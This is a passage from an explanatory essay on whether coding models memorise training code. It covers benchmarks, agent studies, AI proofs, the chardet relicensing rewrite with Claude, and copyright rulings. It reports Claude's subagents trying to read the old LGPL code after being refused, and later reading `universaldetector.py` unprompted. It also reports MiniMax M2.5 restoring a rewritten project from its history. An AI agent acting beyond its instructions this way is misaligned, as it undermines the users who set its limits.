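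None of the models got more than half the answers right for single Python statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini got less than 30% right for single C statements. With blocks of three statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, got about 20% right in Python and less than 10% in C. The models had particular trouble with arithmetic and calls to other functions. They were better at counting how many times a loop would run, perhaps because the answer can almost be read directly from a line such as `for i in range(100)`.

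Roy and colleagues conclude that models generally lack knowledge of what code does and have at best connected some common patterns with the right answers. Their evidence supports this only for the models they tested, which are all now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 11 small open models). Gemini 3 Pro's results on CRUXEval suggest that newer models follow programs much better, although CRUXEval is easier.

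The scoring was also strict, counting an answer only if it matched the recorded value exactly. All the models did better when they were shown three examples and needed to give only an approximate value. *CodeSense* has no scores for programmers, who would normally run the code instead of calculating such values in their heads.

Fixing bugs is closer to what programmers ask of a model. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, models that can search a project, edit its files and run its tests. They used 54 real bugs from two public benchmarks and rewrote parts of the surrounding projects without changing what the programs did. A typical rewrite affected about 7% of the lines. Each agent tried to fix each bug 20 times in the original project and once in each of 20 rewritten versions.

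Mahmud and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three Chinese models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5). These models date from late 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. Each model ran with two sets of tools on both benchmarks, for a total of 16 combinations. The success rate fell in 13 of them, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop, 6.7 percentage points, was for Claude Opus 4.5, and three bugs accounted for about two-thirds of it. Rewriting also raised the agents' costs by up to 23%, often with little effect on their success.

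These drops are small relative to the agents' original success rate, which was roughly 80% of attempts. Some of the failures had little to do with understanding code. The team planted useless lines containing words from the bug report, and these misled Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched for the relevant file. A programmer using the same search would have found those lines too. But the drops may understate the agents' reliance on familiar code, because agents sometimes noticed the strange changes and undid them. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 found the rewrite in the project's history and restored the earlier version.

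### Unfamiliar languages

A model that has learned an algorithm, and not just its usual wording, should be able to write it in a language it has rarely encountered. Sharma and Chopra tested this with esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single character, for moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. A programmer writes `[->+<]` to add one cell's value to the next. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub labels about 685,000 projects as Python but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace.

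Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 80 problems and the documentation for each language. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems, even when it could see the results of running its program and try again up to five times. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

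In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. Sharma and Chopra found that it usually recognised the kind of algorithm it needed but made mistakes when translating it. In Whitespace, it almost never wrote a valid program. This looks like strong evidence that the models' skill depended on familiar languages.

A second study three months later gave a very different picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but let them work as agents with files, ordinary programming tools and unlimited test runs. These are GPT-5.4's results:

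| Language | Best score without agent tools | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages. Weaker models did much worse, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

For Brainfuck, the best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, using named variables to track what each memory cell contained. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a correct program of about 24,500 characters. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64.

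Once GPT-5.4 could test its work and build its own tools, it could express the algorithms in a language with very few public examples, so its low scores in the earlier study did not mean that it didn't know them. It still relied on a familiar language, but a programmer might too, since Brainfuck wasn't designed to be easy to write. Neither study compares the models with people.

The agents also couldn't always apply a strategy they knew. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the generator strategy, it solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. It solved 64 when they gave it a small library of Python helper code for building generators, but no solutions.

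### Solutions that nobody had written

Researchers can also rule out copying by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved, but they first have to make sure it is unsolved. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that were already published, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

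Copying is harder to rule out for a single step of a proof. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how GPT-5 suggested a function that solved a problem in a proof about quantum computing. Aaronson would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it, but he allowed that GPT-5's training data might have included something similar.

The results from 2026 leave much less room for doubt. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks experts had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Quanta Magazine also reported that AI helped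 find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. In both cases, a model that only repeated what mathematicians had written would have given the wrong answer.

In August, an OpenAI model solved a group of major open problems, listed in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One concerned quantum games, and Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on that subject as a graduate student. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. A computer can check one version of the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse*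 (October 2026).

A computer check shows only that a proof is correct. The evidence that these proofs are also original is that specialists had looked for the answers for years without finding them. A model that had memorized only the wording of its training texts could not have produced these proofs, except by extraordinary luck.

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture may be more informative about what models learn from other people's work than the completely new construction. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", and *Scientific American* notes that its tools were already known. The model had evidently learned those tools in a form it could use on a problem where nobody had applied them successfully. A programmer does something similar when they learn a technique from one program and use it in a very different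 one.

We can learn much less from these proofs about how models retain training code. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, so a model may have learned to use a technique through practice as well as from texts that described it. And a model can write an original proof by using a known method in a new way and still be able to recite memorized text, such as the GPL software license.

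## Can a model that has read a program rewrite it independently?

Companies sometimes want a program that does the same job as someone else's without infringing its copyright. One cautious method is a clean-room rewrite, in which people who have studied the original describe what it does, and programmers who have never seen it write a new program from the description. A language model can now write the new program in days. But if the original is public, the model has probably trained on it, so the result may not count as a clean-room rewrite.

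### How a clean room works

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes an arrangement with these steps:

1. A "dirty team" studies the original and writes a specification of what the new program must do.
2. A monitor reads the specification and returns it if it contains anything protected.
3. A "clean team" with no knowledge of the original writes the program from the specification.
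4. The clean team sends any questions through the monitor, who also checks the answers.

The specification for the binary search function `find` might say that it takes a sorted list without repeats, returns the position of a given item or −1, and checks at most twenty items in a list of a million. The clean team would probably write a binary search and might even name its variables `low`, `high` and `mid`, but it couldn't have copied those names from the original.

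The best-known clean room produced a substitute for the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer and connects programs to its hardware. Other manufacturers needed a compatible BIOS to sell machines that could run the same programs, and IBM sued companies that it accused of copying its version. According to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, Phoenix developed its substitute in 1983 and early 1984. Some of its engineers read IBM's code, which IBM had printed in a technical manual, and wrote a specification. To write the new code, Phoenix found a programmer who had never read the manual and had worked with Texas Instruments chips instead of Intel's. It recorded everything that passed between the two sides so it could argue that any resemblance to IBM's code did not come from copying.

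NEC used a clean room for a different purpose in its lawsuit with Intel. NEC sold processors compatible with Intel's 8086 and 8088, and Intel accused it of copying their microcode, the built-in instructions that help run a chip. Tech Monitor reported that the court heard about an engineer who wrote a new version using the hardware, without access to either company's microcode. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. If NEC was right, the hardware left little choice about how to write the microcode, and the similarity between the two companies' versions was weak evidence of copying.

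Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that copyright covers microcode but that NEC had not infringed Intel's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. Gray also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because many chips had shipped without copyright notices. The court treated the clean-room version, written by an engineer who hadn't seen Intel's code, as "persuasive evidence" for NEC, according to Smarter MSP, a technology site. In effect, NEC had made a counterfactual comparison, with the engineer in the role of a model that hadn't trained on the code.

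### Why not let people who know the code rewrite it?

The Sedona Conference recommends that companies normally keep anyone who may have had access to the original program off the clean team, which writes the new version, and suggests questionnaires about people's previous work to find them. If programmers kept only the ideas of code they had read, a company could ask whoever knew the original best to write the new version.

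Companies may use clean rooms because programmers retain the expression in code they read, or because programmers can't prove they haven't. Forgetting the source is no defence, as George Harrison found. A copyright owner has to prove access as well as substantial similarity, so a company has good reason to use a clean room even if its programmers forget every line they read. The practice is therefore weak evidence about what programmers remember, but it suggests that companies are reluctant to risk a product on the claim that readers take only ideas.

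The Sedona Conference's guide is mainly about trade secrets. Trade-secret law can protect ideas, so a company may need to exclude even people who remember none of the wording. Phoenix is a better example for copyright because IBM had published the code.

GNU, a project to write a free replacement for the Unix operating system, has long had contributors who remember proprietary code. Its coding standards (GNU, 2021) forbid contributors to refer to Unix source code while they work. But GNU's *Referring to Proprietary Programs* allows people with "a vague recollection" of how a Unix program works inside to write an imitation if they try to organise it differently, which will probably make the details they remember irrelevant. For example, Unix programs generally saved memory, so a contributor could aim for speed instead and hold a whole file in memory.

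This advice assumes that programmers remember more than the purpose of what they read. Programmers who follow it also change ideas that copyright doesn't protect, because a new method gives them less opportunity to reuse expression they remember. Someone who remembers a proprietary version of `find` that uses binary search could use a lookup table instead, and wouldn't need the variables `low`, `high` and `mid`.

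### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The licence had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and in 2021 Blanchard wrote that he would change the licence if he could.

In early March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence, with the same name and public interface. He had rewritten the library in five days with Anthropic's Claude. As Blanchard explains in *chardet rewrite controversy*, he wrote the requirements, started from an empty repository and told Claude not to use code under the LGPL or the related GPL. The new version was more accurate and 41 times faster.

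Blanchard chose Claude partly for speed and partly because he didn't expect people to trust a rewrite he had typed himself. The old implementation had been in his head "for over a decade", and he wanted to keep his "muscle memory" of it out of the new code. This is one programmer's impression, but it concerns memory for code that someone has maintained for years, which the recall experiments never tested.

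Pilgrim objected within days. In a statement quoted in *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), he said that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had "ample exposure" to the original code and had not worked in a clean room. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation, but replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code doesn't derive from old code, and that he could demonstrate that independence by measuring the result.

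His first reply also said that the rewrite had started with no access to the old source files. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, pointed out that Claude had consulted one of them. Blanchard later published the full session records, which document more:

- On the first day, Claude's subagents, helper processes that it starts for particular jobs, tried to look through the old code. Blanchard refused permission.
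- Blanchard then directed Claude to three old files that dealt with encodings, languages and training data. He had written nearly all of their contents.
- Two days after Claude had finished the detection engine, its subagents read another file, `universaldetector.py`, without being told to. They were checking how some old options behaved. Blanchard had written 510 of its 567 lines and Pilgrim 32.

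According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the files that did most of the detection work in the old version.

### What Claude remembered

Claude did not need to open those files to know a good deal about them. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's design without searching or running anything, it explained how the old library followed bytes through tables of states to rule out encodings, then compared character frequencies to choose among the rest. Willison notes that outsiders can't confirm that Claude trained on chardet, but this description leaves little doubt that it trained on chardet's code or on detailed accounts of it.

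Claude's description also got one formula wrong and left out several components. It gave the names `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE` to states that the real code identifies only by number. A programmer with good gist memory might make this last kind of mistake, remembering what the states were for and inventing sensible names. It also resembles functional memorization, although Claude was describing the program and not rewriting it.

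Blanchard takes the errors as evidence that Claude can't reliably reproduce the old code from its training. But asking for a description is a poor test of that, and an extraction test on the old files would be more informative. Chardet has more than 130 million downloads a month, so public code probably contains many copies of it, and duplication makes memorization more likely.

### Measuring the similarity

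Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and formatting, so renaming variables would not hide a copy. These are some of the results:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

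The average similarity is misleading when one version is much larger than the other. Blanchard added so much other material in 6.0.0 that its average similarity to 5.2.0 was only 3.3%, although the detection code had not changed. The maximum for 7.0.0 is more informative, and it is still very low. JPlag found three matches, with 47 tokens in total. The first was between import statements for different things, the second was in code that sets up a command-line tool, and the third matched a list of language codes with unrelated code.

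A second detector, Copydetect, found more similarities. Part of the new `detector.py` resembled `universaldetector.py`, including a table of encodings to treat as equivalent. Blanchard argues that anyone could derive this table from published standards. But according to the session records, Claude's subagents had extracted a table of encoding names from `universaldetector.py`, so copying seems at least as likely. Any copying may not matter legally, since copyright doesn't protect facts and Blanchard had written most of that file.

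The design also changed. The old library ran dozens of detectors side by side, each with its own running estimate of how likely its encoding was. The new one has 12 stages in sequence, and each either gives an answer or narrows the candidates for the next. In effect, Blanchard followed GNU's advice to organise an imitation differently from the original. He also found that encoding detectors developed separately at Mozilla, Google and IBM use the same basic techniques as the new version, which suggests that these techniques follow from the problem.

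### Low similarity and access

Similarity tools examine only the output, so they can't establish what the programmer or model had seen. Corbet gives the example of a model that translates chardet into Lisp, a very different language. The two versions would share little text, but most people would say that the translation derived from the original. Users can also easily ask a model to rewrite code in another style. If Claude's code would have scored low whether or not it had trained on chardet, the low score is almost no evidence about its training.

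The score is better evidence that Blanchard didn't infringe, because access alone isn't infringement. The Sedona Conference cites a 2008 case in which a judge dismissed worries about a contaminated clean room. Even if the developers had seen the old software, the owners would still have had to prove substantial similarity. Similarly, in a comment about chardet that Willison quotes, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring 7.0.0 to be released under the LGPL, since as far as he knew nobody had identified any protected expression that survived in it.

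JPlag doesn't settle that question either, because courts can also compare a program's structure, as they did in *Altai*. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer whom Blanchard quotes, recommends comparing the architecture as well as the text. Jun accepts that a rewrite with a really new architecture could carry a new licence, whatever tool produced it. On the published evidence, chardet 7's architecture also looks very different from that of its predecessors.

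So Pilgrim is right that this was not a clean room, and Blanchard is probably right that the result contains little or none of Pilgrim's expression. When Blanchard wrote his account, no court had ruled on such a rewrite, and the law firm Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* treats its legal effect as an open question. By then Blanchard had replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which imposes practically no conditions. This avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in code a model wrote, but it doesn't address Pilgrim's objection.

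### A mathematical clean room

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, tries to define when someone can use a model without much risk of accidentally copying its training data. The definition compares a person using a model trained on a whole collection of works with the same person in an imaginary clean room. The clean-room model is trained on the same collection minus a particular copyrighted work and everything derived from it, such as adaptations.

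A user is *blameless* to level β if, whichever work is missing, they have at most a probability β of producing something substantially similar to it or to any other copyrighted work outside the collection. The user may have seen these works elsewhere. A training method offers clean-room protection at level κ if every such user has at most a probability κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real situation. Someone who pastes a text into a model and asks it to repeat the text is not blameless, because they would get the same copy in the clean room.

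Keeping protected code out of the prompt isn't enough alone to make a model's rewrite independent. Cohen imagines a model with a hidden table that lists each training work under a description of its ideas. A user who enters the description gets the work back word for word, without ever having seen it. In a clean-room rewrite, the specification could serve as that description. Cohen proves that an earlier mathematical safeguard, which compares a model's response to each prompt with that of a model trained without the work, doesn't rule this out. The safeguard also allows a user to recover the training data a little at a time over many prompts.

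Cohen's own guarantee depends on differential privacy, the safeguard that Catal and colleagues tested on coding models. It also requires a *golden* collection, in which no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. If both conditions hold, then for a blameless user

probability of copying ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

N is the number of copyrighted works that at least one item in the collection derives from. The values ε and δ measure how strict the privacy is. Adding or removing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ.

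If ε is 5, δ is negligible and N is 200,000, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. A user with a β of one in a billion would have at most a 3% risk of copying. With a β of one in a million, the limit is about 30, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen gives one in a million as sufficient for someone who will accept a 10% risk, but that figure seems to leave out the factor e^ε. With that factor included, β must be about three in a billion. Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical and expects that further assumptions would improve it.

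The conditions are hard to meet for code. Blanchard compared 19 versions of chardet, and a collection containing any two of them would probably not be golden. Cohen thinks it is "hopeless" to get a golden collection large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, but that one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning. The guarantee would then cover only the works in the fine-tuning collection, so it wouldn't help with a program the model had memorized before fine-tuning.

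Nobody can check whether a user is blameless either, including the user. Cohen suspects that a careful person could keep β to about one in a million or one in a billion, but admits there is no good argument for this beyond the observation that people avoid copying every day. The theorem therefore relies on a version of the claim that people can draw on what they have read without reproducing its expression. The cryptomnesia experiments are a reason for some caution about that claim.

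### A model that has never seen the original

The Sedona Conference suggests that AI tools could help in a clean room, assuming they weren't trained on the protected material. If developers published a model's training data, others could check whether it includes that material.

For chardet, the search would have to cover old releases, modified versions, copies inside other projects, translations into other programming languages and the Mozilla code that Pilgrim ported. If the training data contained none of these, the model could not have learned the original's expression from it. A close match in the model's output would then have to come from the instructions, files the model opened while working, the demands of the task or chance.

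Documented training data would therefore serve the same purpose for a model as Phoenix's choice of programmer did for the BIOS. But Blanchard knew the old code when he wrote the requirements, and the subagents opened an old file without being told to, so a proper clean room would also need an independent check of the specification and tools that could not access the original code.

Success with such a model would show that the specification was sufficient for a rewrite, but not whether a model trained on chardet could also rewrite it independently. To find out, researchers could give the same specification to two models that differed only in whether their training data included chardet and its relatives, and have each write the library many times. If both sets of programs were equally close to the original, the task would explain the resemblance, as NEC argued about its microcode. If the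 programs from the model trained on chardet were consistently closer, especially in arbitrary details such as internal names, that model would be relying on its memory of the original.

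## Does the comparison with human learning decide whether training on code is lawful or fair?

Judges disagree about whether training a model is like teaching a person, but so far the disagreement hasn't decided a case. In June 2025 two judges of the same California court took opposite views of the comparison, but both ruled that the developer's training was fair use. The first major appeal ruling about coding models, in September 2026, was based on a different question.

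### Readers, schoolchildren and market harm

US courts weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, favours the defendant.

Three authors sued Anthropic in the Northern District of California over books it had used to train the models behind Claude (*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Judge William Alsup, who had earlier presided over the dispute about `rangeCheck`, reasoned that "everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts" (Publishers Weekly). The plaintiffs also feared that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to fearing that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same (Fortune, 2025). He held that copyright exists to encourage new works, not to protect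 authors from competition.

For the purposes of the ruling, Alsup accepted the authors' contention that the models had kept compressed copies of their books. He asked whether someone who memorised the modern classics and then imitated a blend of their best writing would break copyright law, and answered "Of course not". It mattered more that the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing copies, and that Anthropic had built safeguards to prevent this. On this reasoning, evidence that a model remembers more wording than a programmer does would not make its training unlawful.

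According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, Alsup held that training was "spectacularly" transformative and therefore fair use. He held that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books for a permanent library was not. He also wrote that pirating available books would infringe even if a developer used them only for training and then discarded them. However, in the passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he added that he "need not decide" the case on that rule, so it is not a holding. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, which, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, covered only its past liability for pirated works.

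Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He said that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model can weaken demand for human authors' books by filling the market with similar ones, even if none is a close copy (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

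Meta still won. Chhabria found its training "highly transformative", so the plaintiffs needed a decisive win on market harm. *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* (Chauvet and Lam, 2025) reports that they had offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution. Chhabria limited his decision to "this record", in a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), and suggested that better evidence might have changed the result. His rejection of the comparison with human learning therefore did not help these plaintiffs, though it shows what future plaintiffs would need to prove.

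Chhabria's objection to the comparison concerns market dilution, which depends little on what models retain. A model that had learned plot construction and characterization without retaining a single sentence could dilute the market for novels at least as much as one that had memorized existing novels.

### The Copyright Office's contrast

The US Copyright Office had already criticised the comparison in May 2025, in a pre-publication report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. Like Brauneis, it pointed out that people aren't free to copy books in order to learn from them. It also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories. Training, it said, uses perfect copies that a computer can analyse almost instantly, and the resulting model can create at superhuman speed and scale. Courts may find the report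 persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

The contrast between impressions and perfect copies sets what a person remembers against the files a developer collects before training. A programmer who downloads a project from GitHub also has a perfect copy on disk. The fair comparison for the programmer's memory is with what the model keeps, which is also imperfect. Morris and colleagues' estimates suggest that a model such as OpenCoder could store only a few per cent of its training code word for word.

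Even a few per cent is far more code than any person could recite, so the Office is right that the difference in scale is large. The collected files also matter legally, however little of them the model retains, because a developer needs fair use to excuse copying them.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

The main American case about code began in 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. They did not claim that training on their code infringed copyright. The law firm Skadden (2023) explains that the programmers had published their code under open-source licences, which generally don't restrict how people use it. But the licences usually require anyone who distributes a copy or a derivative to credit the author and include the copyright notice and the licence.

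The programmers therefore relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without this information. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that supported the defendants on this point, noted that the programmers did not claim that the output itself infringed copyright.

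Their complaint described the model much as anselm did on LWN. According to the summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), it said that Copilot identifies statistical patterns in the structure of code and uses them to find the "most statistically likely completion". But it also said that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy and even more often a modified one. An extract in the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) shows that it counted any altered copy that "recreates the same algorithm" as a modification. A model that can put an algorithm into different code has kept something that copyright doesn't protect. The programmers objected to this as well as to copied wording, so their case doesn't fit neatly with the argument that models keep only expression.

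Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their work. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) reports that Tigar allowed an early appeal on that issue in September 2024.

On 16 September 2026 the appeal court upheld the dismissal. Judge Eric Miller, writing for three judges, accepted that the programmers could bring the claim, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But section 1202(b) applies when someone removes or alters information in a copy of an existing work. On the programmers' account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the information.

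Suppose that a file containing the binary search function `find` begins with this comment:

```python
# Copyright 2020 A. Programmer. MIT License.
```

Someone who copies the file and deletes the comment has removed copyright information. On the court's reasoning, a model that generates the same function token by token without the comment has not removed anything, even if every line of code matches. The same would presumably apply to a programmer who typed the function from memory. The ruling depends on whether the notice was removed, so it would not change even if programmers and models learned in entirely different ways.

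"New" here does not mean original or lawful. According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy warned that people could easily read too much into the decision, which allows that generating code may infringe copyright. Miller only refused to turn ordinary infringement claims into DMCA claims. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief on the companies' side, agrees in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that they have no blanket defence. A close match might still serve as circumstantial evidence that somebody had removed a notice from a copy.

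The court's description of Copilot as learning only statistical patterns came from the complaint and was not a finding of fact. At this stage of a case, judges ask whether the plaintiffs' allegations would amount to a legal claim if true, and nobody had yet tested them with evidence about the model.

### What *Doe v. GitHub* leaves open

On appeal, the programmers also argued that the companies had stripped notices from code before training on it. The judges wrote that the "complaint is not about training", Vaughan-Nichols reports, and declined to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had not properly raised it.

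Other programmers could bring that claim, but fair use would be an obstacle. Barry Sookman reports that Chhabria dismissed the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' DMCA claim because Meta's copying was fair use. Section 1202(b) covers only removals that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, would help to cause or conceal infringement. If training is fair use, removing notices for training doesn't contribute to infringement. The input theory may therefore depend on whether training on code is fair use, which neither court has decided in this case.

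Two breach-of-contract claims remain before the district court. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the appeal court had not decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences, nearly all of which require people to keep notices and attribution intact.

These claims could make the distinction between ideas and expression more relevant to the dispute. If a licence requires notices only on copies and derivatives, the court may have to decide whether Copilot's output is either. Cases of verbatim copying would be the easiest for the programmers to win. Cases where Copilot implemented the same algorithm in different code would be much harder, because a person who had learned the algorithm from the same file could normally write such code without including the notice.

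### Do a model's weights contain copies?

Two European courts gave what look like opposite answers to this question in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court considered a claim by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole and don't store particular texts.

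The court held that the models contained the lyrics, even though they existed only as values spread across the weights, because copyright covers copies that people can perceive only with a machine's help. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point about MP3 files. German law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court ruled that this exception doesn't cover a model that retains the works themselves. It also held that OpenAI, not the users who had asked for the lyrics, was responsible for their appearance in the output. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

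A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that it took place in Britain. Getty argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights do not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never have. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

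The judgments conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show that the models recited particular lyrics. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion should count as an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, but did not claim that the model stored the company's photographs. Both findings about storage fit the research on memorization, since a model can store some of its training texts without storing most of them.

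A court that applied the Munich approach to code would have to examine particular programs. If a model could recite the inverse square root function from *Quake III* when given a short prompt, the court could well conclude that the model's weights contained a copy of it. The court would be unlikely to conclude the same about stock code such as `find`. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view, that weights can infringe only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work.

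A finding that weights contain copies would matter most to developers who make their models publicly downloadable. If the weights contained a function under a copyleft licence, distributing the model might mean distributing a copy of that function, subject to the licence's conditions. That would support the Free Software Foundation's old suggestion that a model might resemble a compiled version of its training data, but only for the code the model had memorized.

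### From different learning to different rules

Even if programmers and models learned very different things from code, it would not follow that the law should treat them differently. People also learn in very different ways, and copyright law doesn't give more freedom to people who remember less. Someone who wants separate rules for models has to explain why the difference matters to copyright or fairness.

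Suppose a model kept the halving method from `find`, and the algorithms and rules from every other program in its training data, but none of their wording. If an argument for special rules still applies to this model, that argument doesn't depend on the claim that models keep expression instead of ideas.

### Human limits

Brauneis gives the most developed argument for treating models differently from people. Copyright owners control copying but not reading, listening or watching. Some defenders of training say that it serves the same function as reading, so courts should apply fair use to make it equally free. Brauneis replies that the freedom to read is part of a system designed around human limits, which training probably exceeds.

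A programmer takes hours to read a long program and usually forgets most of its wording. What they learn stays with them unless they teach it or write it down. Letting everyone read freely therefore does copyright owners little harm. But a developer can train a model on millions of programs, make as many copies of the model as it likes, and sell the use of it to people who have never read any of those programs.

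Part of this argument doesn't apply to the imaginary model, because it has no memory for wording. It may remember every algorithm perfectly, but copyright doesn't stop people from reusing algorithms they remember either. The model still exceeds the other human limits, because it learns faster than a person and more people can use what it has learned.

farnz's defence of Copilot suggests an objection. If reading infringes nothing even when the reader retains literal copies, human forgetfulness can't be a condition of the right to read. But lawmakers may have felt able to leave reading free because such people are rare. Their reasons would then not automatically extend to a system that reads everything, and Brauneis needs only this much, since he is arguing against a new exemption for developers and not for a new restriction on readers.

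Brauneis adds that people enjoy or dislike what they read and act on those reactions, while computers have none. This argument is less convincing for code. He argues that a computer's lack of feelings shouldn't excuse a developer from copyright, and it is hard to see why it should count against a developer whose model learned from a sorting routine.

Brauneis writes that human authors usually have to pay something for the works they study, even if only indirectly. This also applies differently to software, because programmers can read public code on GitHub for free. The code's authors ask instead for compliance with a licence, and reading alone doesn't usually trigger its conditions.

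### Scale and competition

The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* criticizes Alsup's schoolchildren comparison because of generative AI's speed, its scale, and its ability to memorize and repeat works. Our imaginary model repeats nothing, so the memorization objection fails, but the other two still apply. The model might even affect the market more than one that had only memorized code, because someone who understands a program's method can adapt that method to more jobs than someone who can only recite the program.

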